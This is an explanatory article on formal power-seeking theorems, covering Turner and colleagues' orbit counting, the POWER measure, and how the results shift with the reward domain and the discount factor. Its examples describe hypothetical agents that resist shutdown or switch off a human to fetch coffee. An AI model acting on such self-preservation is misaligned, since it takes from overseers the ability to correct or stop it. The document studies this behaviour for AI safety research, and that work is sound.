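# How power-seeking theorems depend on what reward is defined over and on the discount factor

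## Background: rewards, discounting and the idea of power-seeking

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about how an idealised agent, one that always makes the best choice, would behave in a simplified environment when its goal is unspecified. They usually show that staying alive and keeping options open is optimal for more goals than giving those options up. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presented the first formal theory of this kind. The theorems interest AI safety researchers because an AI system that resists shutdown or gathers resources would be hard to correct, and the theorems bear on whether such behaviour needs a special cause or comes with almost any goal. The answer depends on two modelling choices: what the goal assigns values to, and how much weight the agent gives to the future.

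### The informal argument and its critics

The idea of power-seeking predates the mathematics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included protecting themselves and acquiring resources. His stock example, in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it would rate any action that lets people switch it off as very bad. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because these are useful for chess, as they are for nearly everything else. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro allowed exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off, but set them aside as irrelevant to most real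 systems.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the claim its standard name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some intermediate aims would improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An aim is "instrumental" if the agent wants it as a means to something else. When Bostrom argued that self-preservation is such an aim, he assumed that the agent has a final goal extending some way into the future, because only then would being around in the future help achieve it. He also remarked in a footnote that a superintelligence with a very high discount rate, which gives later benefits little weight, might see no point in investing in new technology.

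Critics have replied that these arguments project human instincts onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, Yann LeCun and Tony Zador argued that people conflate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance. They argued that intelligence no more produces a wish to dominate than horns do, and that animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

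This only partly answers Bostrom, because he opened his own paper by warning against anthropomorphism. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, though doing so serves most people's goals.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a toy example that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in reply to LeCun and Zador. An agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the agent any instincts or emotions. LeCun replied that the agent has no reason to survive once the coffee has arrived, and that designers would have to be very foolish to leave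 safeguards out of the objective. Zador doubted that the example was typical, and guessed that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy form close to "a set of measure 0", a vanishingly small share of the possibilities.

Russell's example shows that self-preservation can arise without an instinct for it, but not how often this happens. Zador guessed at the frequency without any method of counting. Alexander Turner later complained, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, that nobody in the exchange had noticed what they should be debating. They needed to fix an environment, state their beliefs about what the agent's objective might be, and then ask how probable it is that seeking power is optimal. Those worried about learned behaviour would instead ask how probable it is that an agent learns to seek power.

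The same disagreement continued in 2026. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton held that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start by accumulating all the world's resources. A theorem about ideal agents cannot settle her point, which concerns how real agents work, but it can replace "almost any goal" with a count of goals.

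### States, actions, policies and rewards

The standard formal setting for the counting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions and transitions, with a reward function added to specify the goal. The arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player steers a character through a maze while ghosts chase it, has examples of each.

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as a single screen of the game. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving left. The *transitions* give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. For example, moving left into a ghost leads with certainty to the "game over" screen. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. An *absorbing state* is one that the agent can never leave, such as "game over".

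A *policy* is a rule that selects an action in every state, such as "turn away from the nearest ghost". A *reward function* assigns numbers to whatever the agent's goal concerns. In the basic setting of Turner and colleagues, it assigns them to states. For example, it might give 1 to any screen on which Pac-Man has eaten a cherry and 0 to all others. An *optimal policy* does at least as well as every other policy under the chosen way of adding up reward over time. With the cherry reward and ordinary discounting, an optimal policy in a maze without ghosts takes a shortest path to the cherry.

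These reward functions need not resemble the game's score. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of the maze fixed and vary the reward function, so they can ask what is optimal across many goals.

When reward in an MDP depends only on the current state and action, there is always an optimal policy that uses only the current state, so remembering the past brings no improvement (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). This no longer holds when reward depends on history, as with the goal "visit each corner of the maze exactly once", because the agent's current position doesn't show which corners it has already visited.

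### Weighing the future

Most of the theory assumes that the agent *discounts*. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, their discounted total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 1 ten steps away is worth γ¹⁰, which is about 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.001 at γ = 0.5. Suppose the agent can have either 1 immediately or 3 after ten steps. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth about 1.05, so waiting is slightly better, but at γ = 0.5 it is worth only about 0.003, so taking the immediate reward is much better.

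A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 at γ = 0.5, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The first ten steps supply 99.9% of that total at γ = 0.5 but only about 65% at γ = 0.9. People sometimes call 1/(1 − γ) the agent's horizon for this reason, though the weights keep shrinking at the same rate after that step.

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation of γ, in which the agent has a 1 − γ chance at each step of permanently entering a "death" state with no reward. At γ = 0.9, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of dying at each step, and its chance of surviving ten steps is the same 0.35 as before. This interpretation is useful, but the imaginary death is easy to confuse with the deaths and shutdowns in the power-seeking theorems. The agent's actions can cause or avoid those, but they don't affect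 the chance of the imaginary death.

An agent with γ close to 0 is *near-myopic*, meaning that almost only the next reward counts. When reward attaches to states, the agent cannot influence the reward of its current state, so the first reward its choice affects is that of the next state. Setting γ to exactly 0 in the formula would remove that reward along with all later ones and leave every policy tied. Turner and colleagues therefore define the case γ = 0 as a limit, using the policies that remain optimal as γ shrinks towards 0. These policies greedily choose the available next state with the highest reward.

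As γ approaches 1, the discounted total of a steady positive reward grows without bound, and theorists often switch to *average reward*, the long-run reward per step. Events that happen only finitely many times don't affect this average over an infinite future. Suppose one route gives a reward of 100 once and then 1 per step forever, while another gives nothing at first and then 2 per step forever. The second route has the higher average reward, 2 compared with 1. A discounting agent prefers the second route only if it is very patient, with γ above roughly 0.990; below that, it prefers the first. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) also describes average reward as the regime in which transient effects vanish.

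### Counting goals in a three-outcome game

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting idea with a simplified Pac-Man game that can end in three ways. If Pac-Man goes left, a nearby ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can finish at either a cherry or an apple. The agent chooses the ending with the highest value, which maximises average reward because the agent stays in the final state forever.

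Now take the values 10, 5 and 0 and hand them out to the three endings in every possible way. There are six.

| Ghost (death) | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Death is the best ending in two of the six assignments, and the other four favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli explain this ratio by pairing assignments. In any assignment where death has the value 10, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the cherry the best ending, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes the apple the best. Each assignment that favours death therefore yields two that favour survival, and no two swaps produce the same assignment. Survival is favoured more often because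 it leads to two of the three endings, so the argument needs no premise about instincts or how valuable life is.

A *relabelling* of a reward function permutes its values among the outcomes, so each row of this table is a relabelling of every other. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its relabellings, here the six rows. *Most reward functions* favour one option over another when, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of the orbit, which the option with more outcomes never loses.

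Orbits are useful because there are infinitely many ways to assign real numbers to three endings, and "more than half" of an infinite set has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure it. An orbit is finite, so we can count how many of its members favour each side. Any three different numbers give the same result as 10, 5 and 0, with two members favouring death and four favouring survival. If two values coincide, the orbit is smaller. For example, 10, 0 and 0 can be assigned to the endings in three ways, one favouring death and two favouring survival. If all three values are equal, the orbit has a single member, which favours neither side. The definition uses "at least as many" to allow for this tie, though in this game the number of members favouring survival is always at least twice the number favouring death.

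The advantage grows with the number of outcomes on the larger side. If there is one way to die and 99 ways to survive, each with a different value, death is best in one out of every hundred relabellings. The formal theorems extend this pairing of relabellings to environments that involve many steps and chance, and Turner and Tadepalli extend it to agents that do not optimise.

This count gives every reward function in an orbit equal weight, however likely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be far more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. LeCun's remark that designers would include safeguards amounts to a claim that people will pick their reward functions from the minority, and the count cannot refute that. It does show that Omohundro's "perverse" goals are not rare in this small game, where the goals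 that favour death make up a third of each orbit when the values all differ.

### What a reward can be about

The count in the table depends on what its columns list. Suppose they listed death by a red ghost and death by a blue ghost separately, and the agent could reach either by going left. There would then be two deaths and two fruits, so the count would be tied. The maze would be as dangerous as before, because only the list of things that can receive a value would have changed.

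The *reward domain* is the set of things to which a reward function assigns numbers, and the literature uses several. Reward over *states* assigns a number to each single screen of Pac-Man. Reward over *trajectories* assigns a number to the whole sequence of screens in a game, so it can be higher for eating the cherry before the apple than for the opposite order, even if both games end on the same screen. If the agent cannot see the whole state, as when a robot has only a camera, the corresponding sequence is its *observation history*, which is everything it observed. Reward over *action histories* depends on the agent's actions as well as its observations. It can therefore differ between two games that look identical on the screen, for example when Pac-Man stands in a corner and the player pushes the joystick left into one wall or up into the other. Each of these domains can express every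 distinction that the simpler ones can, so each gives the counting argument more outcomes to permute. Having more outcomes does not necessarily favour survival, because the agent may survive in the added outcomes or it may not.

The three-outcome game also assumes that its agent cares only about where it ends up. In a larger maze with both fruits many steps away, a near-myopic agent would instead compare the screen that follows a move left with the screen that follows a move right. Each move leads to one such screen, so neither offers more options at that range.

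For any power-seeking theorem, we can ask how the count changes when reward is defined over trajectories or action histories instead of states, and how it changes as the discount factor γ moves between 0, where almost only the next reward matters, and 1, where only the long run matters.

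## The counting argument when reward depends on the current state

In the three-outcome game, the agent only had to compare endings. In most environments, it also collects reward along the way, and chance affects where it goes. Turner and colleagues extended the counting argument to such environments for reward functions over states. Their result that holds for every discount factor requires the options on each side to match exactly, including their timing, but their result for average reward allows a much looser match. Both use the same pairing of reward functions as the three-outcome game.

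### Visit distributions

Before swapping values between states, we need to know how much each state's reward contributes to the agent's total. Fix a starting state s, a policy and a discount factor γ. Each time the agent is in a state, credit that state with the discount weight of that moment. Where chance plays a part, multiply the weight by the probability of being in the state. The resulting list, with one number per state, is the policy's *visit distribution* from s:

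f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ · (probability of being in each state after t steps)

Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and can move to state 2 or state 3, both absorbing. If it goes to state 2, it spends one moment in state 1 and every later moment in state 2, so its visit distribution is (1, γ/(1 − γ), 0). The second entry is the sum of the later moments' discount weights, γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). If it goes to state 3, the last two entries are swapped. At γ = 0.9, the two distributions are (1, 9, 0) and (1, 0, 9). The entries of any visit distribution add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 10, because the weight of every moment goes to some state.

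Now write the reward function as a list r in the same order, say (0.2, 0.5, 0.7). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7 for state 2 and 0.2 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.5 for state 3. These are the ordinary discounted totals, with the terms grouped by state instead of by time. The value of any policy is therefore the product

V(s, γ) = f(γ) · r

and the optimal value V* is the largest such product over F(s), the set of all visit distributions available from s. The regrouping works because a state has the same reward at every visit. If the agent got reward for eating the cherry before the apple, no single number would belong to the cherry screen.

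Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if it is strictly better than all the others for at least one reward function and discount factor. Dropping the rest never changes the optimal value, so in their proofs they can ignore policies that are at best tied for optimal.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve goals in general. To measure it at a state s, they ask how well an optimal agent would do from there, averaged over a distribution D of possible reward functions R:

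POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the agent's current state, because the agent receives it whatever it does next. Without the subtraction, a state could count as powerful just because its own reward is high on average under D.

With the current reward excluded, the discount weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the factor (1 − γ)/γ makes them add up to 1. At γ = 0.9, the future rewards have a total weight of 9 and the factor is 1/9. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the future rewards that an optimal agent would collect, on the same scale as the rewards. Unlike V*, it doesn't grow without bound as γ approaches 1. It also changes continuously with γ, so its values at 0 and 1 are well-defined limits.

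Suppose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An absorbing state with reward x has an optimal value of x/(1 − γ). Subtracting x leaves xγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives x, which averages 1/2. The absorbing state in Turner and colleagues' example environment therefore has a POWER of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two such rewards averages 2/3. With n lasting choices one step away, POWER is n/(n + 1).

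Delaying a choice lowers POWER. An agent that must pass through one further state before choosing among three lasting places has POWER (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4. This exceeds 2/3, the POWER of an agent that can choose between two lasting places immediately, only when γ is above 2/3.

Counting reachable states wouldn't measure the same thing as POWER. Turner and colleagues compare an environment where the agent can stay in a state for only one step with one where it can pick the better state and remain there. Reachability measures don't distinguish the two environments, but POWER is higher where the agent can stay. They also prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so a patient agent can gain or lose much POWER in one step only if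 it can't return in one step.

POWER assumes that an agent knows how to use its options. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which are each reached by a single action hidden among an astronomical number of alternatives. With uniform rewards, the starting state's standard POWER is 5/6 for a fully patient agent. Their version of the measure that accounts for what the agent knows gives 3/4 for an agent that can find only the other three final states.

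### Containing a copy

POWER depends on the distribution D. If D nearly always gives the absorbing state a high reward and every other state a low one, the absorbing state has more POWER than a state with many choices. Claims that hold for "most" reward functions therefore need a comparison that can be made by relabelling states, and Turner and colleagues compare visit distributions.

A set B of visit distributions *contains a copy of* a set A if some relabelling φ of the states turns every member of A into a member of B. φ may only swap states in pairs, so applying it twice restores the original. Since a visit distribution records weights as well as states, the copy has to reach corresponding states at corresponding times.

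In an extended version of the Pac-Man game, each move leads first into a corridor. The left corridor leads to the ghost, and the right corridor leads to a choice between the cherry and the apple. Pac-Man then stays where he ends up. The visit distribution for going left puts weight γ on the left corridor and γ²/(1 − γ) on the ghost. Swapping the left corridor with the right one and the ghost with the cherry turns this into the visit distribution for going right and taking the cherry. The set of visit distributions for going right therefore contains a copy of the set for going left, plus the distribution for taking the apple.

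At γ = 0.5, each corridor and each final state has weight 0.5. Suppose the rewards are 2 for the left corridor, 10 for the ghost, 4 for the right corridor, 0 for the cherry and 6 for the apple. Leaving out the starting state, which contributes equally to both sides, going left is worth 1 + 5 = 6 and going right to the apple is worth 2 + 3 = 5, so this reward function favours death. After the swap, the left corridor has 4, the ghost 0, the right corridor 2 and the cherry 10. Going left is worth 2, and going right to the cherry is worth 6.

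The general proof follows the same steps. Moving the entries of a visit distribution f and a reward list r in the same way leaves their product unchanged, so φf · φr = f · r. Suppose r favours the smaller set A, so that the best value in A, call it v, is higher than anything in B. Now relabel the rewards:

- Each copy φf in B is worth under φr exactly what f was worth under r. One of those copies is therefore worth v, and the best value in B is at least v.
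- Each f in A is worth under φr exactly what φf was worth under r, because φ undoes itself. Since φf belongs to B, that was less than v, so everything in A is now worth less than v.

The relabelled reward function φr therefore favours B. Two different reward functions can't have the same relabelled version, because undoing the swaps recovers the original. So every orbit has at least as many members that favour B as favour A.

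The pairing works in only one direction, which is why a larger set can have a strict majority. In the corridor game, suppose the rewards are 10 for the apple, 6 for the ghost, 4 for the right corridor, 2 for the left corridor and 0 for the cherry. Going right is worth 7 and going left 4. After the swap, going right is still better, by 6 to 2. This reward function and its partner both favor going right, so neither is cancelled by one that favors going left.

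Turner and colleagues state their results for distributions over reward functions, and they permute those distributions. A single reward function is the special case in which the distribution gives that function probability 1. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the resulting theory the "Orbital Markov Model" but argues that the theory does not establish that AI systems will pursue goals catastrophically.

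### Exact copies, at any discount factor

By Proposition 6.6, if the visit distributions available from state s contain an exact copy of the non-dominated ones available from state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions over reward functions. The proof places no condition on γ, so the result holds at every γ from 0 to 1, for patient and near-myopic agents alike.

Proposition 6.9 concerns the agent's next move. Take two actions a and a′ in state s, and suppose that the visit distributions of policies that choose a contain a copy of those that choose a′. Turner and colleagues then prove two things for every γ from 0 to 1:

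- If the agent can't return to s after choosing a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ on average, for most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by choosing one of those actions (or an action with the same effects) in s, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most distributions.

The condition in the second result keeps the agent's other actions from affecting the comparison between a and a′. An action is optimal only if no alternative has a higher value. If a third action led to the same states, swapping rewards among those states could raise its value above that of both a and a′.

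If action a also offers an option outside the copy that is strictly best for some reward function, the reverse statements fail for γ strictly between 0 and 1. Some orbits then have a strict majority favoring a, and no orbit has a strict majority against it.

The proposition applies to a robot that can either let people switch it off, which puts it in an absorbing "off" state at the next step, or walk into a corridor where it can stand still forever. Standing in the corridor is identical to being off except that one state is swapped for the other, so avoiding shutdown is optimal at least as often as accepting it at any discount factor. If the corridor also leads to other places worth settling in, avoiding shutdown is optimal more often. This holds even if the robot can still shut down later, because the proof doesn't require the two sets of outcomes to be separate.

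The conditions are hard to meet, however. If the robot could leave by either of two doors into different rooms of a connected house, it could reach every room through either door. The condition about other actions would then fail for each door taken alone. The result about POWER would still hold, because it doesn't need that condition.

The timing has to match too. If the left corridor is removed from the Pac-Man game, the ghost kills him one step after he goes left, while the fruits remain two steps away. Going right then contains no copy of going left, because every policy that goes right divides its weight between the corridor and a fruit. At γ = 0.5, going left is worth the ghost's reward, and going right is worth half the corridor's reward plus half the better fruit's. There are 60 ways to assign the values 10, 9, 6, 0 and 0 to the five states, including the starting state, and 32 of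 them favour the ghost. When the ghost has a high value, going left collects all of it, whereas going right needs high values on both the corridor and a fruit to do equally well. Survival still leads to more endings, but at this discount factor it isn't optimal for most members of that orbit.

### Looser copies, with average reward

The corridor doesn't affect the choices of an agent that maximises average reward, because the agent passes through it only once. Turner and colleagues describe such an agent's options by *recurrent state distributions*, which give the long-run share of time it spends in each state. These are the limits of (1 − γ)f(γ) as γ approaches 1. If the agent ends up in an absorbing state, that state has a share of 1. If it alternates between two states forever, each has a share of 1/2.

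Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns, D and D′, all available from the same starting state. It has two hypotheses:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- No pattern in D or D′ shares a state with any non-dominated pattern outside both sets.

For most distributions over reward functions, a pattern in D is then at least as likely to maximise average reward as a pattern in D′. The copy now has to match only where the agent spends its time in the end, not the route it takes there. The hypothesis about shared states, like the condition on other actions in Proposition 6.9, keeps the swap from changing the value of the patterns outside the comparison.

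Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever, such as "off". Its only assumption is that the agent can also reach some other state and stay there. Swapping the two states gives the copy. D contains every long-run pattern except being off, so the comparison covers every pattern and the condition on shared states holds automatically. Most reward functions therefore make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than "off". If there is a third state in which the agent can stay, the reverse statement is false.

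In the Pac-Man game without the left corridor, this restores the two-to-one majority of the three-outcome table. The length of the route makes no difference. Suppose people will switch the robot off unless it first completes a thousand-step plan. If the plan works, completing it is average-optimal for as many relabellings as a single step to the side would be. Turner and colleagues therefore argue that nobody needs to write down an exact model of the real world, because any reasonable model would contain enough other lasting outcomes.

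This argument depends on the assumption that those outcomes exist and have the right form. Suppose a robot alternates between working and charging, cannot remain in either state, and can switch itself off when charging. Being off is a pattern with one state and staying on is a pattern with two, so no relabelling turns one into the other. If the three states receive rewards of 10, 10 and 0, there are three possible assignments. In one, "off" has 0 and staying on is better. In the other two, "off" has 10 while staying on averages 5, so shutdown is optimal for two-thirds of this orbit.

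Another exception occurs when the robot will eventually break down whatever it does. Every policy then has the same long-run pattern and earns the same average reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer one to another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results are ill-suited to environments with only one such pattern, and to agents that see only part of the state or are only approximately optimal.

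### The size of the majority

"Most" in these theorems means only that, in each orbit, the larger side is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the smaller side. Alexander Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives a lower bound on the larger side's share. Under average reward, if the larger set of long-run outcomes contains n separate copies of the smaller one, the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit.

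In the post's example, an agent can take candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and a hug. This is the three-outcome game with candy in place of death, and the same swaps show that waiting is optimal for at least 2/3 of the orbit, with ties counted in favour of waiting.

With n copies of the smaller set, there are n ways to swap that set with one of its copies. After each swap, the copy that received the high values is strictly better than all the others, so the n groups of partners don't overlap. Each reward function that favours the smaller set therefore has at least n partners that don't favour it.

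Turner and colleagues calculate the share of reward functions for which an agent avoids shutdown in a small grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. The grid world has eleven states, and they assume the agent can stay in any of them. If one state represents shutdown, the other ten count as copies of it, so a patient enough agent avoids shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions.

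When the sizes don't divide evenly, the bound is slightly lower than the exact proportion. Suppose that two lasting outcomes follow from death and 51 from survival. Survival then contains 25 separate copies of death's pair, so the law gives a lower bound of 25/26, or about 96.2%. *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* conjectures that the exact proportion, 51/53 (also about 96.2%), is a valid bound. It also conjectures a version in which the larger set is strictly optimal for almost all reward functions.

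The post adds that a reward function for which death is strictly suboptimal makes it optimal to avoid death in every situation, not just the one where the counting was done. This holds only while the agent can still reach something better than death. For example, if death ranks second to the cherry, dying is optimal once the agent can no longer get the cherry.

As with the red and blue ghosts, a high share such as 10/11 depends partly on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. Splitting every outcome in two leaves the proportions unchanged, but a reader commented that splitting only the candy would change them, and Turner agreed. In a May 2023 note, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because of how training uses reward.

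### Where more POWER is not the better choice

The move that gains the most POWER need not be the one that is most often optimal. Turner and colleagues prove this in an appendix with a small environment, and Turner's forum post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019) gives an example with the same structure. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third. A trade school graduate can still go to college.

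Trade school keeps all three careers available, while college rules out the third. Suppose the third career consists of staying at the trade school, and all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of being at trade school approaches 3/4, the average of the largest of three such rewards, and the POWER of being at college approaches 2/3. But starting with trade school is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions, those that rank the third career highest. For the others, it is best to go straight to college, because going to trade school first delays the better reward.

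The theorems are consistent with this. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply because the college careers come one step later through trade school, so they aren't exact copies of the direct route. Theorem 6.13 does apply to the three final careers. It correctly implies that the student will more often end up in one of the two college careers than in the third, but it doesn't cover the POWER of the schools on the way.

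Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, explained in a comment on TurnTrout's post how POWER differs from the probability of being optimal. POWER is an average of how much reward the agent can get, so each possible course of action contributes according to how often it is optimal and how much reward it yields when it is. The probability of being optimal depends only on the first of these. The school example also involves two starting points, since the POWER of trade school describes the prospects of someone already there, while the choice of school depends on where the student starts.

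An agent may also gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next. Turner and colleagues compare this to a consumer who earns money to spend it. An agent usually has to abandon other outcomes at some point to reach the one it values most. The theorems for state-based reward don't imply that it will delay this as long as possible.

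## How the count changes with what reward is defined over

At each of T steps, an agent presses button A or button B. If its first press is A, the screen goes blank permanently. If its first press is B, the screen reads "ready", and each later press shows a digit, 0 for A and 1 for B. The buttons still work after the screen goes blank, but pressing them doesn't change what the agent sees.

If we don't know what the agent wants, we can model its *utility function* by drawing one number for each possible outcome of the whole episode, independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and every outcome is equally likely to be the best. The probability that B is the better first press is therefore the share of outcomes that follow from B, and that share depends on what counts as a separate outcome.

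If utility depends only on the final screen, A leads to one outcome (blank) and B leads to two (0 or 1), so B is optimal with probability 2/3, as survival was in the three-outcome Pac-Man game. If utility depends on the observation history, A still leads to one outcome, a run of blank screens. With three presses, B leads to four (ready-0-0, ready-0-1, ready-1-0 and ready-1-1). With T presses, B leads to 2^(T−1) outcomes, so it is optimal with probability 2^(T−1)/(2^(T−1) + 1). If utility depends on the action history, the presses made on the blank screen count too. With three presses, A then leads to four sequences (AAA, AAB, ABA and ABB) and so does B, so neither first press has an advantage.

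| Utility depends on | Outcomes after A | Outcomes after B | B optimal, T = 3 | B optimal, T = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Observation history | 1 | 2^(T−1) | 4/5 | 1024/1025 |
| Action history | 2^(T−1) | 2^(T−1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If reward is defined over observation histories instead of final screens, the two live outcomes become 1,024 (at T = 11) while the blank outcome remains one, so the live outcomes' majority grows. Including actions in the histories splits the blank outcome into 1,024 as well, and the majority disappears.

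The three answers are consistent because they count different sets of goals. Take an agent that values a final blank screen at 10, a final 0 at 5 and a final 1 at 0. Its best first press is A, whichever domain we use to write the goal down. The choice of domain changes the orbit, the set of relabellings in which we count this goal. Over final screens, the orbit has six members, two of which favour A. Over observation histories with three presses, the same goal has the values 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0, which have 30 distinct arrangements. Six of those favour A. Over action histories, it has four 10s, two 5s and two 0s, which have 420 distinct arrangements. Six of those strictly favour A, six strictly favour B, and in the other 408 both buttons can lead to a 10.

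### The pixel-flipping analysis

Alexander Turner published an analysis of this kind in August 2021, using a much larger environment. The agent sees a black-and-white image of n × n pixels, and at each of 50 steps it chooses one pixel to flip. If it flips pixel 1 on its first move, it "dies", meaning its later actions don't affect what it observes. Turner compared this move with flipping pixel 2, after which the agent keeps control of the image.

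He concluded that the strength of the option-preserving tendency, meaning a majority in favour of keeping more outcomes reachable, depends on the reward domain. Utility functions over action histories have no such tendency, utility functions over observation histories have a strong one, and reward functions over states have a moderate one.

The strong result comes from an image of 100 × 100 pixels. Dying leaves one observation history. After flipping pixel 2, the agent chooses which of the 10,000 pixels to flip 49 more times. Any two different sequences of flips produce different images at the step where they first differ, so there are 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ observation histories. By the scaling law for separate copies, flipping pixel 2 is at least as good as dying for at least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the relabellings of any utility function. Turner compared the remaining fraction with the chance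 of picking the same atom twice when drawing at random from the whole universe. That chance is about 10¹¹⁷ times larger than the fraction.

Turner's argument also covers actions that merely reduce the agent's control. Suppose the first move leaves the agent able to flip only two of the pixels from then on. It then has 2⁴⁹ observation histories available, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. The unrestricted set contains about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ separate copies of that smaller set, so the majority is again overwhelming. (Turner's own figure is 10¹⁸², because he rounded 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴ before dividing.)

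Defining utility over whole histories, or trajectories, also removes the timing problem that limited the state-based theorems. The Pac-Man game without a left corridor then has three outcomes: dying at once, reaching the cherry through the corridor, and reaching the apple through the corridor. Each outcome has a single value, so we can swap any two of them however long they take. Survival is optimal for at least two-thirds of every orbit, and the calculation doesn't involve a discount factor.

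In a deterministic environment, the side with more observation histories always contains a copy of the other side. Turner concluded that the theorems apply beyond Markov decision processes, to any agent that has finitely many options, each a probability distribution over outcomes, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that this kind of relabelling can redirect any decision-making that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

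### Why adding up rewards weakens the effect

Turner used an image of only 2 × 2 pixels for the state-based count. When reward is defined over observation histories, flipping pixel 2 leads to 4⁴⁹ outcomes, about 3 × 10²⁹, against one for dying. He then turned the environment into a Markov decision process whose states also include the time step and whether the agent is alive, and in which the final image lasts forever. Only that final state matters to an agent that maximises average reward. Turner counted one such state for death and 2⁴ = 16 for survival, which gives survival a share of 16/17.

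The exact share is slightly lower. The agent flips exactly one pixel at each step, so after 50 steps an even number of pixels differ from the starting image. Only eight of the 16 images meet that condition, so survival is optimal with probability 8/9 when rewards are independent and continuous.

"Moderate" describes this small image better than it describes state-based reward in general. With 100 × 100 pixels, an agent that survives can end on any of roughly 1.5 × 10¹³³ images, so the majority is about 10¹³³ to one. There are far fewer final images than the 10¹⁹⁶ histories, because flipping the same 49 pixels in a different order gives a different history but the same final image.

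Turner's explanation is that a discounted sum of rewards is a very special kind of utility function, because it gives each screen the same reward wherever that screen appears in a history. In the two-button game with 11 presses, an arbitrary utility function over observation histories has 1,025 independent values, while a reward function over screens has four, one each for blank, ready, 0 and 1.

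Those four numbers can't represent most preferences between histories. Suppose the agent has pressed B and has two presses left. Repeating whichever digit has the higher reward is always optimal, so the mixed continuations 0-1 and 1-0 are never strictly best. An arbitrary utility function could rank ready-0-1 above everything else. Goals like that account for half of B's advantage when utility is defined over observation histories, but they aren't counted when utility is summed reward.

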